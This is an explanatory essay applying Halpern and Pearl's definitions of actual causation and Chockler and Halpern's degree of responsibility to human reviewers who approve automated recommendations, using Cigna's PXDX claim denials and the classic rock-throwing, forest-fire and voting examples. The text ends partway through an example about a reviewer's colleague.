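# Counterfactual degrees of causal responsibility for humans who act on automated recommendations

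## A human approval written as a causal model

A counterfactual degree of causal responsibility is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far an event caused an outcome. It is calculated by comparing what happened with what would have happened if certain events had gone differently. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed the best-known measure of this kind in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), using a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. The measure applies to votes and firing squads. It also applies when an automated system recommends a course of action and a human approves it, which is now common in fields from healthcare to software development. When harm follows, at least two parties have contributed: the reviewer, who approves, refuses or overrides the recommendation, and the developer, who designed and released the system.

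### Denials in batches

In March 2023 two American news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how the health insurer Cigna refused to pay for certain tests and treatments. Cigna's PXDX (procedure-to-diagnosis) program compared each claim with a list of the procedures that the company accepted for each illness, and marked the claim for denial if the two did not match. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, then signed the denial without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

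At least some of the denials were wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

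Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings. In its answer to a lawsuit over the program, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm", and Healthcare Dive reports that the company says it does not use artificial intelligence to review claims. The causal question is the same whether a lookup list or a neural network produces the recommendation. The case differs from many others because Cigna both built the system and employed the reviewers. A hospital or a bank often buys its system from another firm, and the two may then end up on opposite sides of a dispute.

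Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California took their allegations as true, as a court must at that stage. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not reasonably read that promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Some plaintiffs could therefore pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits with leave to amend it. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue claims about the program because Cigna had produced unrebutted evidence that PXDX never processed their requests, so their denials were not "fairly traceable" to its use.

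No court has yet ruled on whether Cigna did what the plaintiffs allege. When the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August, two named plaintiffs remained and the two sides were still exchanging evidence. According to that filing, the argument over whether the suit may proceed as a class action would run until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

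Would Cigna have paid if the doctor who signed van Terheyden's denial had refused? Laws and regulations in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which suggests that without a signature there would have been no denial. But Cigna employed a number of medical directors, and ProPublica did not report what happened to a batch if one of them declined to sign it. If a colleague would have signed it instead, the refusal would have changed nothing for the patient. The doctor could then say that refusing was pointless, and whoever built the system could argue that a doctor had approved every denial. Someone must still answer for the harm, but it is not obvious that we can use an account of causes to decide who, or in what proportion.

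A causal account covers only part of fault. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left an agent's intentions and alternatives out of their definitions, although they thought both necessary for moral judgement. Their example is Harry Truman, who was unquestionably partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

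### Variables, equations and interventions

The insurance case reduces to three variables, each with the value 0 or 1:

- R = 1 if the system wrongly recommends denying a claim, and 0 if it does not.
- H = 1 if the reviewer approves the denial, and 0 if the reviewer refuses.
- Y = 1 if a wrongful denial follows, and 0 if the insurer pays.

R stands for everything the developer contributed, from the design of the list to the decision to release the program. That is a crude way to represent a company's conduct, but it keeps the arithmetic short.

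These three are the model variables; the technical word is "endogenous". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, separates them from background or "exogenous" variables, whose values come from outside the model. Let U₁ gather up whatever led the system to recommend denial, such as the entries on the list and the diagnosis code that the clinic typed in. Let U₂ gather up whatever led the reviewer to approve, such as the workload and the monthly scorecard on which Cigna recorded how many PXDX cases each doctor had cleared. Structural equations then state how each model variable gets its value from the others:

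R = U₁

H = U₂

Y = min(R, H)

The last line makes Y equal to the smaller of R and H, so a denial goes out only if the system has recommended it and the reviewer has approved it. The equals sign works as it does in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left and never the reverse. If an outside reviewer forces the insurer to pay, Y becomes 0, but H still records the original reviewer's approval.

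A context assigns a value to each background variable. In the actual context, U₁ and U₂ are both 1, so R = 1, H = 1 and Y = min(1, 1) = 1. If the equations contain no loops, each context has exactly one solution, found by working forward from the background variables. The equations contain no probabilities. Halpern represents uncertainty with the background variables and, where necessary, a probability distribution over their values.

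The equations are useful for working out what would follow from changing a variable. An intervention on H, written H ← 0, replaces the equation H = U₂ with H = 0 and leaves every other equation unchanged. The workload and the scorecard are still there, and U₂ is still 1, but they no longer determine what the reviewer does. Someone who learns that a doctor refused to sign may infer that something about the claim looked odd and may also revise their opinion of the recommendation, whereas setting H to 0 gives no information about the claim and changes only what follows from H.

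Halpern argues that it is not circular to define causation using a model that already contains causal relations, because the equations describe what would happen under interventions in general and leave open which event caused which outcome on a particular occasion. For example, Y = min(R, H) holds for the insurer even on a day when it denies no claims. Two people who accept the same definition of a cause can still disagree about which equations fit the case. Halpern counts this as an advantage, since informal and legal arguments about causes are often about how to model the case. In the insurance case, they would mostly argue about the equation for Y.

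### The but-for test and its failure

These tools are enough for the oldest and simplest test of causation. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it, with everything else running its course. We apply the test by intervening on a single variable and recomputing Y.

Halpern's example is a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and a match dropped by an arsonist. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, the equation uses min. If the wood is dry and either is enough, it uses max, the larger of the two values. In claims review, the min equation fits an insurer whose payment system issues a denial only when the program has marked the claim and a doctor has signed. The max equation fits an insurer whose system rejects any claim that carries either the program's mark or a doctor's denial.

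| | R | H | Y = min(R, H) | Y = max(R, H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The system does not recommend denial (R ← 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The reviewer refuses (H ← 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both interventions together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With min, the but-for test correctly identifies both the recommendation and the approval as causes, because the patient would have been paid if either had been absent. The test doesn't measure degrees of causation, so it can't rank the two parties.

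With max, neither party counts as a cause under the but-for test. If the reviewer refuses to deny the claim, the program's mark remains, and max(1, 0) is 1. If the program doesn't mark the claim, the reviewer is still willing to deny it, and max(0, 1) is also 1. Yet the claim was wrongly denied, and the denial depended on what the two parties did together, because the patient gets paid when both variables are 0, as the bottom row of the table shows. Philosophers call this pattern overdetermination, in which two events both happen and take full effect, and each is enough for the outcome by itself.

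If we accept the result and conclude that neither party caused the harm in such cases, a company could clear itself of having caused harm by arranging for someone else to be sufficient for it as well. Suppose the same insurer at first had no reviewers, so that H was always 0 and the program's mark alone decided each claim. The recommendation was then a but-for cause of every wrongful denial. When the insurer adds a doctor who signs, nothing changes for patients whose claims the program has marked, yet the recommendation is no longer a cause of their denials, and neither is the new signature.

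The but-for test also fails outside insurance. Chockler and Halpern describe an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter made the difference, so by the but-for test no vote caused the victory. They also discuss a story from the philosophical literature in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so by the but-for test Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to break. This is preemption, in which one event brings about the outcome and prevents a backup from doing so. Halpern and Pearl's remedy, in outline, is to repeat the test under a contingency, meaning with some of the other variables set to values they did not actually have. In the insurance case, if the program's mark is set to a different value, the reviewer's choice decides whether the patient gets paid.

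### Habit, inattention and redundancy

People who call a reviewer a rubber stamp may mean that the reviewer always agrees with the system, does not think, or could not have changed anything. These are separate claims, and only the last is about what would have happened to the patient if the reviewer had chosen otherwise.

A doctor who has approved a thousand recommendations out of a thousand may have paid no attention, or may have carefully checked each one and found it sound. In the least flattering case, the doctor follows the system whatever it recommends, and H = R replaces H = U₂. Under the min equation, the approval is still a but-for cause of the denial, because the intervention H ← 0 replaces H = R just as it replaced H = U₂, and Y falls to 0. The doctor's habit explains why nobody should have expected a refusal, but it doesn't change what a refusal would have done.

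Whether a reviewer thinks about a case is a question of psychology. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect research on why people who supervise automated systems so often stop thinking. People who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Automation bias leads them to accept suggestions even when these are wrong, and the better a system usually performs, the less practice they get at stepping in. An average of 1.2 seconds per claim is strong evidence of some kind of inattention. The California judge went further and reasoned that doctors working at that speed could not even oversee the program, so on the plaintiffs' account the program had denied the claims and no physician had. That conclusion concerns who exercised judgement, which the plans and California law required of a doctor.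 It can hold even if every signature was necessary for the denial it approved.

A choice is causally redundant when the outcome would have been the same had the chooser alone chosen otherwise. This depends on the equation for Y, not the equation for H. A conscientious doctor's choice is redundant under the max equation even if she spends an hour on the file before reaching the wrong conclusion, while the choice of a doctor who clicks without looking is not redundant under the min equation. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes a reviewer, Debby Day, whose choice clearly was not redundant. Day worked in a different review process at Cigna, in which nurses prepared the files. In the case of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, she noticed that a nurse had entered the mother as the patient, and corrected a mistake that would almost certainly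 have led to a denial. Day said her superiors wanted her to work faster. Such pressure makes a reviewer less likely to catch the next mistake, but a reviewer who does catch it can still change the outcome.

The reviewer's habit of following the system does affect the verdict on the developer. Under the max equation, neither party passed the but-for test when the reviewer decided independently. The result changes if the reviewer follows the system, so that H = R. If the system had not recommended denial, the reviewer would not have approved one, and Y = max(0, 0) = 0. If only the reviewer had refused to approve the denial, Y = max(1, 0) = 1. The recommendation is now a but-for cause of the denial, but the approval is not. A developer therefore has a weaker defence if its reviewers copy the system than if they would have made the same mistake unprompted.

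These facts require different kinds of evidence. Approval rates and time logs are evidence of habit and inattention, but both can look very bad even at a company where any doctor could have stopped any denial. Establishing redundancy requires knowing what the company did, or would have done, with a refusal. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the California case. Any that record what happened to unsigned batches would be better evidence of whether the doctors' choices mattered than the figure of 1.2 seconds.

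## When an event counts as an actual cause

The but-for test identifies no cause under the max equation, so Halpern and Pearl repeat the test under a contingency. The hard part is deciding which contingencies to allow. If we allow all of them, Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken bottle, because without Suzy's throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy's.

Halpern and Pearl proposed their first definition of an "actual" cause in *Causes and Explanations* in 2001. They tightened it in the paper's journal version in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In all three versions, an actual cause is a cause of one particular outcome, such as the denial of van Terheyden's claim. The definitions don't cover statements about what tends to happen, such as "Hurried review causes wrongful denials."

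### The three conditions

Let M be the model, u the context, X = x the suspected cause and φ the outcome. X can stand for one variable or for several. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context. ¬φ means that φ is false, and [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true after an intervention that sets X to x′. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

AC1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.

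AC2. φ depends on X under a permitted contingency.

AC3. No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 requires that the event and the outcome both happened, so a doctor who refused to sign cannot have caused a denial by approving it. AC3 excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" would also count as a cause, since undoing both would have prevented the fire too. Most cases depend on AC2, which is the only condition whose wording differs between the versions.

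In the original version, we divide the model variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and, roughly speaking, the variables through which X has its effect. W contains the variables off to the side, which we may set to values they did not actually have. AC2 holds if there is some such division, some value x′ for X and some values w for W that satisfy both of the following:

AC2(a). (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ

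AC2(b). (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← zₐ]φ for every subset Z′ of Z

Here zₐ stands for the values that the variables in Z′ actually had. AC2(a) is the but-for test. Under the contingency W = w, changing X must prevent the outcome. AC2(b) is a sufficiency condition. If X keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur under the contingency, even if we return any of the variables in Z to their actual values. Without AC2(b), almost anything could be a cause. For example, the wet forest needs both sources to burn, so if we remove the lightning as our contingency, there is no fire when nobody sneezes, and we could call the sneeze a cause.

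The updated version keeps AC2(a) and strengthens the sufficiency condition:

AC2(bᵘ). (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← zₐ]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now survive even if we put only part of the contingency in place and leave the rest of W alone.

The modified version replaces both parts with a single requirement:

AC2(aᵐ). There is a set W of other model variables, with actual values wₐ, and a value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← wₐ]¬φ.

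We may now freeze other variables at their actual values, but not set them to different ones. Freezing a variable makes a difference only if it would otherwise have changed with X. The sufficiency condition is no longer needed, because if X and W have their actual values, the equations reproduce what happened, including φ. Halpern calls a choice of W, its values and x′ that satisfies AC2 a "witness" to the causal claim.

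### The forest fire

In the dry forest example, L = 1 represents the lightning, MD = 1 the dropped match and FF = max(L, MD) = 1 the fire. To test whether the lightning is a cause under the original definition, we put MD in W and set it to 0. Without lightning, FF = max(0, 0) = 0, so AC2(a) holds. With lightning, FF = max(1, 0) = 1, so AC2(b) holds. The updated definition adds only the case where MD stays at 1, and the fire occurs in that case too. The lightning is therefore a cause under both definitions, and the same reasoning shows that the match is also a cause.

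Under the modified definition, we cannot set MD to 0 when testing L alone, because the arsonist did drop the match. If we hold MD at 1 and remove the lightning, FF = max(0, 1) = 1 and the forest still burns. The same holds for the match, so neither event is a cause by itself. If X instead stands for both L and MD, setting both to 0 gives FF = 0, which satisfies AC2. Neither event satisfies AC2 alone, so the pair also satisfies AC3. The pair is therefore a cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

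In the wet forest, where FF = min(L, MD), removing either event prevents the fire, so each is a cause by itself under all three versions. Under the modified definition, AC3 then rules out the pair as a cause, since either event alone satisfies AC2. Halpern sees some merit in both ways of treating the dry forest. Under the older versions, the lightning is a cause there, as most people would say. The modified version gives different answers for the dry and wet forests, whereas under the older versions each event is a cause in both.

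The insurer example with the max equation has the same causal structure as the dry forest example. On the original and updated definitions, the recommendation and the approval each caused the denial. On the modified definition, they caused it together, and each was part of the cause. Both answers avoid the but-for test's conclusion that a wrongful denial can have two willing contributors and no cause. The definitions disagree partly over vocabulary, because Halpern says that "part of a cause" on the modified definition often corresponds to what people ordinarily call a cause. Every version gives a yes-or-no answer, so we can't use it to determine whether the doctor or the developer contributed more.

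### Two rocks and one bottle

The simplest model of Suzy and Billy has three variables: ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws, and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. Either throw would shatter the bottle, so BS = max(ST, BT). This model has the same structure as the dry forest example. Both throws are causes under the original and updated definitions, and parts of a cause under the modified definition. The model omits the fact that Suzy's rock reached the bottle first. The same equation would describe two rocks hitting the bottle at the same instant, in which case it would be reasonable to call both throws causes.

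Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables. SH = 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH = 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact:

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0

BS = max(SH, BH)

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
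| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw fails the plain but-for test because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, so the modified definition lets us freeze BH at 0. With BH frozen, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause under this definition. If he doesn't throw, Suzy's rock still hits, and freezing any of the other variables at their actual values only helps ensure that it does.

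The original and updated definitions reach the same verdicts in a different way. If BT is set to 0, the bottle breaks if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, and returning BH to its actual value of 0 makes no difference. If ST is set to 0 instead, the bottle breaks only if Billy throws, so AC2(a) holds for his throw. But AC2(b) fails, because it requires the bottle to break when Billy throws even if BH is returned to its actual value of 0, and then the bottle survives. No other division of the variables makes his throw a cause. The row of the table in which Suzy does not throw and BH stays at 0 is therefore why Suzy's throw is a cause on the modified definition and why Billy's is not a cause on the older two.

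Halpern and Pearl defend SH and BH against the possible objection that these variables put the answer into the model by hand. They make a similar complaint about another repair, which gives BS separate values for "shattered by Suzy's rock" and "shattered by Billy's rock", and say that it borders on cheating. Their defense of SH and BH is a model that doesn't record whose rock did what. At each moment, a rock hits the bottle if someone throws one and the bottle isn't already broken, and the bottle is broken if it was broken before or has just been hit. Suzy throws at the first moment, Billy throws at the second, and someone finds the bottle in pieces at the third. Suzy's throw still comes out as a cause of the bottle being broken at the third moment, and Billy's does not. Her throw doesn't make that outcome happen sooner, because the bottle would have been in pieces by then anyway.

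Halpern and Pearl conclude that, to show which of two rival events was the cause, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them it was. In a murder trial, this might be the side from which the bullet entered the body. In a dispute over a denied claim, it might be a log entry showing whether the payment system acted on the program's mark or on the doctor's signature. Without such a variable, the definition has to treat the two events alike.

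### Why the definition changed twice

The first revision answered a counterexample by Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires a different gun. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The prisoner's death is given by D = max(min(A, B), C), with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Clearly C killed the prisoner, and A did not contribute to the death by loading a gun that nobody fired.

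The original definition nevertheless makes A's action a cause. We can put B and C in W and imagine that B shoots, though B actually didn't, and that C does not. The prisoner then dies if A loads the gun and lives if A doesn't, so both parts of AC2 hold. The updated definition blocks this because it also requires the prisoner to die when A loads the gun and only part of the contingency is imposed. If we set only C to 0 and leave B at its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives even though A has loaded the gun. The modified definition doesn't let us suppose that B shoots at all.

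*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) later showed that the repair had a side effect, which is that a cause can consist of more than one event. Other researchers had proved that this can't happen under the original definition, and Halpern and Pearl had mistakenly claimed that it still couldn't after the 2005 revision. Suppose that a candidate wins if A votes for her or if two scanners both register B's vote. A also controls the scanners and will set both to 0 if A doesn't vote for her. In fact both people vote for her and both scanners read 1. Under the revised definition, the two readings together are a cause of her victory, but neither is a cause alone. The readings affect the result only if A doesn't vote for her, but A then sets both scanners to 0, so restoring one reading to 1 is not enough for her to win.

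Other counterexamples remained after the 2005 revision. In one that Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee, and the victim drinks it and lives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. The antidote is a cause under both the original and updated definitions, because survival depends on it in the contingency where the assassin adds poison.

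The example is awkward because it has the same equations as the dry forest. One variable is 1 if the assassin holds back, another is 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and the victim survives if either is 1. As Halpern pointed out, a definition that uses only the equations must treat the antidote the same way as the lightning. Under the modified definition, the antidote alone is therefore not a cause, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are. Halpern finds this "not so unreasonable", although he allows that intuitions may differ. The main alternative is to add information about which contingencies are normal.

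The modified definition does better with a lamp that has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are at −1, so the lamp is on because B and C match. On the older definitions, A's position is also a cause, because if we move B to 1, the lamp is on with A at 1 but off with A at 0. On the modified definition, we can't move B, and A's position is neither a cause nor part of one.

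An election produces a similar oddity. If one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, the two votes for the loser are not causes of the victory under any version of the definition. But if we add a third candidate who gets no votes, those two votes become causes under the original and updated definitions. Under these definitions, we can move eight of the winner's votes to the newcomer, so that the winner leads the newcomer by 9 to 8. If one of the loser's supporters also switched to the newcomer, the two would tie. The modified definition does not allow us to move the eight votes.

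In 2005, Halpern and Pearl considered a rule that only allowed freezing variables at their actual values. They rejected it, arguing that some genuine causes can be identified only by setting other variables to values they did not have. The dry forest was one of their examples. Ten years later Halpern adopted the rule despite this drawback, much of which is made up for by the notion of being part of a cause.

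Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a loan decision to defend freezing, which can look like a trick designed to get Suzy's case right. An applicant's gender may affect the decision through salary, which a lender might legitimately consider, and through the lender's prejudices about who repays, which should play no part. To isolate the effect through salary, we change the applicant's gender but hold fixed the lender's actual view of the applicant's reliability. On this account, X is a cause if it passes the but-for test given some other fact that was actually true. Suzy's throw passes given that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

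This defence has limits because some facts are strange to hold fixed. In a variant of the coffee story, the assassin adds the poison only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and the victim was never in danger. Yet if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival on all three versions. Halpern again has to appeal to what is normal to avoid this result.

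### Where the versions agree

Halpern proved that every but-for cause that consists of a single event is a cause under all three versions of the definition. The proof leaves W empty, so there is no contingency. AC2(a) and AC2(aᵐ) then reduce to the but-for test, and the sufficiency conditions hold because every variable keeps its actual value. If a denial cannot be issued without a doctor's signature, the signature is a cause of the denial under all three versions.

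A second theorem covers cases in which the but-for test fails. If an event is a cause or part of a cause on the modified definition, it is a cause on the original and updated definitions. The dry forest shows how the proof works. On the modified definition, the lightning and the match are a cause together, so changing both prevents the fire. If the change to the match is the contingency, the fire depends on the lightning, as AC2(a) requires. The fire must also occur under that contingency when the lightning strikes. If it didn't, changing the match alone would prevent the fire, and the pair would violate AC3. The full proof extends this argument to any number of events and to the subsets in the sufficiency conditions.

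The converse is false. In the lamp example, switch A is a cause under the two older definitions but not even part of a cause under the modified one, so the modified definition is the strictest of the three. The safest way to establish that an approval contributed to a harm is to show that it is at least part of a cause under the modified definition, because it then counts under the other two as well.

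The difference matters in a pollution case with two companies. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the case is like the dry forest. If it takes 80, only A is a but-for cause, since the fish would have died even if B had dumped nothing. On the modified definition, B is then not a cause. On the older definitions, the answer depends on how much A could have dumped. B is a cause if A could have dumped 50 kilograms, since B's 60 would then have made the difference, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or none. It is odd for B's causal role to depend on an option A never took, but it is also odd for B to have no role, and Halpern says the right answer isn't clear. He notes that the usual aim in law is to treat B as a contributor.

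Under every version, one event can cause a second, and the second can cause a third, without the first causing the third. Halpern and Pearl show this with a story about a sick patient. A doctor treats the patient on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. One dose cures him and two would kill him, but he would survive without any. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and holding back causes the patient to be alive on Wednesday. Yet Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive, because without it he would have lived whether or not Tuesday's doctor treated him. The same caution applies to developers. Showing that a recommendation caused an approval, and that the approval caused a harm, does not prove that the recommendation caused the harm, so we have to test that claim directly.

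### How hard it is to find a cause

With three variables we can check every contingency by hand, but the number of contingencies grows exponentially with the size of the model. If there are 30 other variables and we can freeze each one or leave it alone, the modified definition allows 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause on the modified definition is NP-complete. We can quickly check a proposed witness, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If the suspected cause consists of several events, AC3 also requires us to rule out every smaller part of it, which puts the problem in a somewhat harder class called D₁ᴾ.

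The older definitions are harder still in general. Even when we know the right contingency, we have to check the sufficiency condition for every subset of Z, and on the updated version for every subset of W too. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) shows that the problem on the original definition is NP-complete if every variable has two values, but otherwise complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class one level above NP. On the updated definition, the problem is at that higher level even for single events and two-valued variables, and it is harder again for causes made up of several events. For large models, *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) offers approximate algorithms with adjustable precision. An approval that passes the but-for test needs no such search, because we only have to change one variable and solve the equations again.

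### Is there a right version?

Halpern writes that he would ideally prove that one of the versions is the right definition of actual causation, but he knows of no convincing way to argue for such a conclusion. He thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. His evidence for the modified definition is that it does well on the examples and is simpler than the others. Halpern and Pass also prefer it because it is the easiest to state and to extend beyond structural equations.

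Agreement with examples is weaker evidence for a definition than it may seem, because people already know which answer they want in cases like Suzy and Billy, and each new version has been adjusted to fit the cases the last one got wrong. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that new definitions are still being proposed and met with counterexamples, and that some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several. It also describes Halpern and Pearl's account as the most influential. The choice of version makes no difference if a reviewer's approval was a but-for cause of the harm, but if the approval was causally redundant, an expert who says it caused the harm should name the version as well as the model.

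## From cause to degree of responsibility

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, the original definition makes each of the eleven votes a cause of the victory. It does the same for each of the six winning votes in a 6–5 result, although any one of those six voters could have changed the result alone. Chockler and Halpern distinguish the two cases with a measure based on how many other things we must change before the outcome depends on the event in question.

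### Counting the changes

The degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome φ is 0 if X = x is not a cause of φ. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of variables, not counting X, whose actual values we must change to reach a contingency that satisfies AC2. Chockler and Halpern used the original form of AC2, so the contingency must also meet the sufficiency condition.

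If only one voter in the 11–0 election switches sides, the candidate still wins 10–1. For her vote to be decisive, five of the other voters must switch first, making the result 6–5. So k = 5 and her degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. The five people who voted for the loser have degree 0 because they did not cause the victory. The same reasoning applies to every result in between.

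| Result | Votes to change first (k) | Degree of each winning vote | Sum over the winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| 10–1 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 9/4 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 8/3 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 7/2 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

In the 6–5 election the degrees add up to 6, so they cannot be shares of a single victory. A degree of 1/6 means that five other people would have had to vote differently before this voter could have changed the result, not that the voter produced a sixth of it. Chockler and Halpern remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

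The degrees sometimes add up to 1, which makes them easy to mistake for shares. If n events each suffice for an outcome, we must undo n − 1 of them before the outcome depends on the last one, so each has degree 1/n. For the insurer with the max equation, the wrong recommendation and the approval therefore get 1/2 each, but with the min equation they get 1 each. If someone multiplied van Terheyden's $350 bill by these degrees, the two parties would owe $175 each in the first case and $350 each in the second, for a total of twice what the test cost.

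The degree of responsibility does avoid one bad result of the but-for test. Suppose an insurer's program decides claims alone, and the insurer then adds a doctor whose decision is also sufficient for a denial. If both favor denial, the but-for test no longer counts the program's recommendation as a cause, whereas its degree of responsibility falls only from 1 to 1/2. With nine such doctors it would fall to 1/10, so a company can still lower the degree by adding people.

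This kind of dilution can be desirable in engineering. Chockler and Halpern also use the degree of responsibility to check computer programs. If a program meets a requirement in three of its states, each state has degree 1/3, and the requirement would still be met if any two of them failed. When the outcome is a harm, a low degree likewise means that the harm was robust, so one person's refusal would not have prevented it.

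### What the count misses

Since k counts only the changes needed, it does not reflect how many other people were equally decisive. A voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have degree 1, though the second might reasonably feel responsibility is more widely spread. This example led Halpern to start work on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a total among several parties.

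The count also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold up to 999 pounds. It collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage there and someone else leaves 100. By their definition, both people have degree 1, because the porch would have held if either had stayed away. Chockler and Halpern mistakenly give the degree as 1/2.

The proposed remedy gives each variable a weight and replaces the formula with wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)), where W is the lightest set of variables that satisfies AC2. Both people still get a degree of 1, because neither needs a contingency. The weights would separate them if the porch could bear only 99 pounds. Either load alone would then be too much, and the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

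The original definition of a cause creates a further problem. In the story of the prisoner, A loads a gun that B never fires. The definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, but only under a contingency that changes what both B and C did. The formula therefore gives A a degree of 1/3 for a death to which A contributed nothing. Under the updated definition A's degree is 0, so the result depends on which definition the formula uses.

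### Suzy's throw and the reviewer's colleague

Chockler and Halpern give Suzy, whose rock shattered the bottle just before Billy's would have, two different degrees of responsibility. In their introduction it is 1/2, because her throw becomes decisive if we suppose that Billy does not throw. That is correct for the simple model, BS = max(ST, BT), where Billy's degree is also 1/2. In the better model, which records whose rock hit the bottle, the formal definition gives Suzy 1 and Billy 0.

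Her throw is decisive if we hold BH at its actual value of 0, so that Billy throws but his rock doesn't hit. This changes no variable from its actual value, so k = 0 and her degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1.

This is odd because her throw is not a but-for cause. Halpern later summarizes the measure as giving a degree of 1 if the outcome directly depends on the event and strictly between 0 and 1 for any other cause, which doesn't fit Suzy's throw. The discrepancy comes from what the formula counts as a change. If Suzy holds back, the equations make BH equal to 1, so keeping it at 0 overrides one of them. But the formula doesn't count this as a change, because BH was actually 0.

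Chockler and Halpern can recover the answer of 1/2 with a refinement that Halpern and Pearl had considered, in which only certain "allowable" settings may serve as contingencies. Billy's aim is perfect by assumption, so it may be unreasonable to consider a case in which he throws, Suzy does not, and his rock still fails to hit. If we exclude that case, we have to suppose that Billy does not throw, which changes one variable and gives Suzy 1/2. (Readers of the preprint should know that Chockler and Halpern there give her two possible degrees as 0 and 1/2 in the discussion, an error that they corrected in the journal.)

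A reviewer with a colleague behind her is in Suzy's position. Suppose the system has recommended a wrongful denial. Let C = 1 if a colleague is willing to sign anything she refuses, and let B = 1 if the colleague actually signs:

B = 1 if C = 1 and H = 0; otherwise B = 0

Y = max(H, B)

| | H | C | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| She refuses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
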